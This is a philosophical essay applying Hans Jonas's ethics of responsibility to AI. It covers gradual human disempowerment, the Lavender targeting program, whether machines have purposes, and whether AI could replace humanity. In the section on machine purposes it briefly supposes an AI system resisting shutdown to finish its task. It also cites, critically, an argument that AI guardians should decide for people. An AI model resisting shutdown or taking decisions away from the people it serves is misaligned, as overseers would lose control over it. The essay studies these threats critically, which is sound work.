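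Jonas held that we have a duty to preserve the existence of beings who can bear responsibility, so human survival alone doesn't fulfill it. Our successors' contentment wouldn't show that we had fulfilled it either, because he thought we might have shaped their wishes ourselves.

It is less obvious that this future breaches the duty. Its inhabitants still bring up children, nurse sick friends and keep promises. Jonas's two models of responsibility are the parent and the statesman, and only the statesman has gone. Medieval peasants had no say in government either, yet they lived genuinely human lives. But their king was human, and other people could blame him, resist him or replace him. In the imagined future, no human can affect what becomes of humanity, so nobody can carry out the imperative of responsibility.

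Some losses of human agency are temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilization and have no realistic way to regain it. It rates human agency from 0 to 1 and treats the probability of permanent loss as a separate quantity. An occupied country might score close to 0 and still recover. People might also keep their parliaments and elections after these had stopped making any difference, so the survival of democratic forms is weak evidence that people still have influence.

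### Who answers for what a machine does

Jonas said little about computers, and once remarked that the problems they raised could not particularly interest a philosopher. In *Réflexion sur la responsabilité de l'IA*, Ngono and Tambanga quote his reply when asked whether people who let computers settle a matter are handing over an uncomfortable responsibility. He said that subjects make decisions and bear the responsibility for them, and that a machine can never take that responsibility away. But he added that it would be serious if computer systems made individuals matter less than a smoothly running social machinery.

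Both remarks can be true. A judge who signs whatever sentence a program recommends is still answerable for it, though he has stopped judging.

Wojewoda (2025), in *The Ethics of Responsibility*, examines how people come to act like this judge. He uses the term "adiaphorization", from the Greek for something morally indifferent, to describe how people in a large organization follow a procedure, ask only whether it is efficient and no longer see a moral question in what they do. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman described this in bureaucracies, and Hannah Arendt in people who carried out orders during the Holocaust. Wojewoda thinks intelligent machines make it worse. As tools become more autonomous, people can do more with them but see less of how it happens. With a simple tool, a person sets the goal and chooses the means. With a more autonomous one, the person sets only the goal, and eventually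 the machine defines its own tasks and the person sees only the result.

Wojewoda takes three ideas from Jonas to counter this. People should imagine the bad consequences of a machine before they use it. They should not expect it to behave responsibly in return, since it isn't a conscious subject. And because responsibility comes with power, the people who design, train, own and use the machine remain responsible.

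Wojewoda's main case is Lavender, a program the Israeli army used to mark suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad in Gaza as targets. Relying on a 2024 report in +972 Magazine, he writes that the army kept human oversight to a minimum, used the program although it was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, and accepted the deaths of bystanders. An intelligence officer told the magazine of spending about 20 seconds on each target. The army has denied that it uses AI to identify militants and says its analysts examine every target independently.

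Wojewoda goes too far in concluding that when an army transfers responsibility to algorithms, nothing connects the person who decides with the consequences. If the report is accurate, somebody decided that an error rate of 10 percent was acceptable, or about a hundred wrongly marked people for every thousand on the list. That was a decision about killing, and the person who made it is responsible for it. But the army did lose the step in which someone looks carefully at an individual case and can refuse.

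In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Elke Schwarz (2026) argues that much of the discussion about responsible military AI focuses too much on whether a weapon complies with the law. She understands responsibility as a relation between persons, in which the people a weapon affects count as human beings and not as data points.

Wojewoda's milder example is a diagnostic robot that drives a patient to despair by truthfully telling him that further treatment is pointless. He thinks only humans can currently weigh truth against life in such a conversation. That claim is risky to rely on, since AI models can already deliver bad news gently. A better reason to have a doctor in the room is that she has to answer for the diagnosis and will therefore want to be sure of it.

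Ordinary morality is enough to condemn careless targeting and careless medicine, and neither threatens the idea of Man. Jonas's duty would apply if people stopped using their own judgment in nearly every field, until nobody knew how. Wojewoda's remedy is "technical phronesis", Aristotle's practical wisdom applied to machines. Institutions would have to teach it until responsible use became a habit, but he doesn't explain how an army at war would acquire that habit.

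Ngono and Tambanga deny that AI could bear responsibility in our place. On their reading of Jonas, a responsible being needs consciousness, freedom, a will and feelings as well as power, and AI has only power. They also deny that AI can be an *object* of responsibility, something we must look after for its own sake, because Jonas thought we owe this only to beings with vulnerable purposes of their own. We are still responsible for what AI does, just as the owner of a dam is responsible for a flood without owing the dam anything. They conclude that progress in AI increases human responsibility.

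Ngono and Tambanga also draw on a myth Jonas wrote, in which God gives up his power so that the world can exist and leaves people to care for it. They ask whether human powerlessness could make a machine responsible in the same way. It couldn't, because giving up power does not create anyone able to answer for its use. In the myth, God's withdrawal makes people responsible only because they already have the freedom and understanding that responsibility requires.

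### Losing influence through useful steps

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose control of their civilization without anyone intending it, even if no AI system ever tried to seize control. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people influence them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. But they give more weight to a less visible cause, which is that these institutions need human workers and human minds to function, and AI could remove that need.

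| | Why it serves people now | How AI could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms need workers, and wages make the workers into customers | AI does the work, so less money reaches households and firms produce less for them |
| Culture | Ideas spread through people, so ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI systems create and spread ideas, including harmful ones, without human followers |
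| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate | Taxes come from AI profits, and machines do the administration and policing |

Oil states illustrate the last row, since governments funded by oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens. Attempts to solve one problem can also make another worse. If AI takes most jobs, a government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living when the state no longer depended on them.

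Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which people stay prosperous, but most economic activity no longer concerns them and they can't direct it. In the more extreme "absolute disempowerment", people can't even secure necessities, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

There is little sign of either yet. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labor's share of American GDP has stayed around 60 percent for over a century. Some other measures show that share falling, but the fall began long before current AI systems.

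*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes the same process in private life. As AI improves, people let it make more of their decisions, until deciding for themselves would only bring worse results and so seems illogical. The paper calls the loss of autonomy a threat "for which no reward can adequately compensate", which is close to Jonas's view that no gain justifies risking the essence of man.

Jonas had described a similar momentum, in which people freely take the first step with a technology and are slaves to the later ones. In both accounts each step is useful, anyone who holds back loses out to competitors, and the harm accumulates slowly. But Jonas worried that people had too much power over nature, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people may end up with too little power over anything. They also explain better than Jonas did why the later steps would be hard to reverse. Voters can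 still change the course of a city built around the car. But voting, striking and disobeying orders work largely because somebody needs the people who do them. By making people less needed, AI could weaken the usual ways of correcting the mistakes it causes.

This is awkward for Jonas, who held that people are responsible only for what is in their power. Once people had lost their influence, they would violate no duty by failing to use it. The whole duty would fall on earlier generations, who still had the power but could see only a series of sensible decisions to hand tasks to machines that did them better.

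The argument has several kinds of critics. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* doubts that institutions now serve people as well as Kulveit and colleagues suppose. If institutions serve people less well than that, people have less to lose, but they are also less able to notice a decline and stop it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own things. If AI systems can't own property, everything they earn goes to human shareholders. Even if they could earn wages, companies can copy them so cheaply that competition might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. On this view, a few people would probably become enormously powerful. Only a few dozen people lead the main AI companies and countries, and if their AI advisers were truthful, these leaders would see the danger coming and could agree to stop. The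 essay guesses that a future in which well-behaved AI disempowers *everyone* is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

This is a good reason to think that some people would keep their influence, but a world run by a few dozen people is hardly reassuring. It also shows a weakness in Jonas's duty, because a handful of oligarchs could keep responsible beings in existence. The idea of Man might then survive even if everyone else had lost any say in public life. The older rules of justice condemn such a world more clearly than Jonas's imperative does.

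Kulveit replies to critics of this sort in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. People who study the economy expect the state to step in, and people who study the state expect culture to restrain it. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all these institutions would be losing their need for people at the same time. The point applies to shareholders too, since shares have value only while a state enforces the owners' rights.

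Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers, considering only the feedback that speeds the process up and overlooking how people interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on its use. Jedlička expects conflict between groups whose living depends on AI and groups that have lost theirs to it, and expects Europe, China and the United States to develop differently.

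He is surely right that people won't all submit quietly. But his examples also support the view he is criticizing. The government sent troops against the Luddites, and the machines stayed. The screenwriters succeeded because studios still needed their scripts. Resistance therefore has its best chance while employers and governments still depend on people. This makes Jonas's advice to be careful at the beginning more specific than he made it.

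*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks why handing over decisions to AI should be bad. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that if AI really served their interests, keeping it from deciding might be a grave mistake. It compares people to a ten-year-old, whom nobody lets make important decisions. But Jonas thought good parents raise children who will one day decide without them. AI guardians who never gave the decisions back would fail at that, however kind they were.

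Some kinds of delegation leave people responsible for their own lives. A patient who trusts her surgeon can still ask questions, get a second opinion and refuse. For any handover, one can therefore ask whether people could take the decision back and whether they would still have the skill to make it. In 2009 the autopilot of an Air France airliner disconnected over the Atlantic when ice blocked the plane's speed sensors. The pilots had full authority over an aircraft that could still fly, but they stalled it, and all 228 people aboard died. Investigators found that the crew had had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. A parliament that had let AI write its laws for fifty years might likewise have the authority to take over the work but lack the skill to do it.

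### Whether a machine has anything at stake

Ngono and Tambanga largely take for granted that machines lack a will of their own. Jonas had argued for something close to this in "Cybernetics and Purpose", an essay in *The Phenomenon of Life*. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had proposed that a machine behaves purposefully if it uses feedback to reach a goal. On their account, a torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship, correcting its course until it hits, pursues the ship much as a cat pursues a mouse.

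Jonas's argument against them runs roughly as follows.

1. Serving a purpose is different from having one. The torpedo serves the purpose of the people who fired it.
2. Feedback connects sensing with moving, but an animal also needs a reason to move. The cat chases the mouse because it is hungry.
3. Hunger and other needs arise from metabolism, since an organism must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings or die.
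4. A machine exists whether it runs or stops. For an organism, Jonas wrote, "to be going is its very existence".
5. Only the organism therefore has something at stake in what it does, and only the organism has purposes of its own.

The argument is persuasive for torpedoes, and it also applies to current AI. A model that sits unused on a disk for a year is not harmed. Even if an AI system resisted shutdown to finish its task, Jonas would say that the task matters to whoever set it, not to the system.

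Functionalists, who define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes, think it doesn't matter what a mind is made of. For them, wanting something means being in a state that, given one's beliefs, makes one seek it, and silicon could have such states. They can say that Jonas confuses how purposes arose with what they are. Evolution first produced desires in bodies that had to eat, but a mathematician wants to prove her theorem for its own sake, and would presumably still want to if she never needed food again. Jonas's side can answer that a machine might go through all the right states while nothing mattered to it, and neither side has a test that would convince the other.

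Some biological cases also count against step 4. Tardigrades, tiny animals that live in moss, can dry out until their metabolism almost stops, then revive when they get wet. Frozen human embryos have grown into healthy children after decades in storage. If a frozen embryo is only potentially alive, it is hard to see why a switched-off machine couldn't be potentially alive too.

Researchers in artificial life, who try to reproduce features of living things in machines and software, have treated Jonas's condition as a design goal. Ezequiel Di Paolo, who draws on Jonas, simulated a robot that moved toward a light and whose artificial nerve cells changed their connections whenever their activity left a certain range. When he swapped its left and right sensors, the robot first moved away from the light but eventually adapted and approached it again. It had never met this disturbance before, but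 its existence did not depend on recovering. In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed going further with robots made of soft, easily damaged materials. These robots would monitor their own condition and have to act to preserve it.

Fragility is probably not enough to make a machine care whether it survives. Suppose an engineer builds a laptop that permanently erases itself unless it finds a power socket every day. Few people would think that it minds being erased. The laptop has something at stake if that only means depending on its own activity to continue existing, but if it means caring, the difference between organisms and machines in step 4 doesn't prove that machines can't care. Jonas could add that an organism, unlike the laptop, builds and repairs the body it may lose. But engineers may one day build a robot that does this too, so his argument gives us reason to doubt that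 present machines care without ruling out that future ones could.

Responsibility also requires more than having something to lose. A bacterium can starve, but we don't hold it responsible for anything. It is less clear whether responsibility requires a mortal body. Theologians have long imagined angels, who neither eat nor die, as free to obey or rebel, and the idea doesn't seem contradictory. It is plausible that only a being that can itself suffer harm would understand why harm to others matters, but that is a psychological claim, and Jonas's account of metabolism doesn't establish it.

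### Whether AI could take humanity's place

If a machine could bear responsibility, it might seem to satisfy Jonas's duty even after humans had died out. Some writers on existential risk use definitions that allow this. Toby Ord, for example, wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents we create.

Sauchelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, shows that whether we could survive as AI systems depends on what we think we are. According to animalism, each of us is a biological organism, so a machine without a biological body can't be one of us, and we would be extinct in a world with only such machines. According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind. If minds need biological brains, the result is the same. But if functionalism is true, some AI systems might each count as one of us, and their survival without *Homo sapiens*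 might not be our extinction.

Sauchelli also describes a case that is hard for animalists, in which the environment deteriorates so badly that people gradually replace everything except their brains with artificial parts. An animalist would have to call this extinction, even though the same people would seem to still be there, with their memories and plans. Sauchelli doesn't choose between the theories, but he doubts that AI systems can be some of us, because he isn't yet convinced that digital machines could have the right kind of consciousness.

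Jonas's view doesn't fit neatly with either the psychological approach or animalism. He wanted to preserve a capacity for responsibility rather than a species, which brings him closer to the psychological approach. But some psychological theories imply that we would all cease to exist if a disaster erased everyone's memories, whereas Jonas's duty would remain as long as people could learn to take responsibility again. He also thought that only living bodies could have purposes, which in practice excludes the same machines that animalism excludes. His argument for continuing humanity is that humans are the only responsible beings that we know of, which could change. However, his imperative refers to genuine *human* life, and he distrusted anyone who wanted to replace existing humans with better ones.

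Some people would welcome such successors. One can compare humanity to the European aristocrats who lost their influence during industrialization, while most other people gained and many aristocrats stayed rich. If AI systems have interests, their gains might count too. But the aristocrats' descendants could still vote, stand for office and run companies, so the comparison supports sharing power with AI that has interests more than it supports a future in which humans have no power.

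Several of Jonas's conclusions about AI survive without his biology.

| Conclusion | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| People must not permanently lose the ability to decide and answer for humanity's future | The value of responsibility |
| Makers and users must answer for what their AI systems do | Their power over those systems |
| Nobody can wrong a machine | Jonas's biology, or another argument that machines have no interests |
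| No machine could ever bear responsibility | Jonas's biology, and the claim that only a being with something at stake can be responsible |
| We must not let AI replace humanity while we don't know whether it can bear responsibility | The priority of the bad forecast |

The last of these applies Jonas's rule in a way he did not. Suppose philosophers were 90 percent sure that certain AI systems could bear responsibility. Replacing humanity with them would still carry a 10 percent chance of leaving nobody who could bear it. Keeping humanity avoids that risk, and the AI systems could still exist alongside us. Functionalists can accept this reasoning unless they are certain that functionalism is true.

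The reasoning changes if humanity is doomed anyway. Sauchelli imagines a pandemic that kills every human through no fault of the AI systems that remain. The last people might have good reason to leave those systems running, because even a small chance that the systems could bear responsibility would be better than none.
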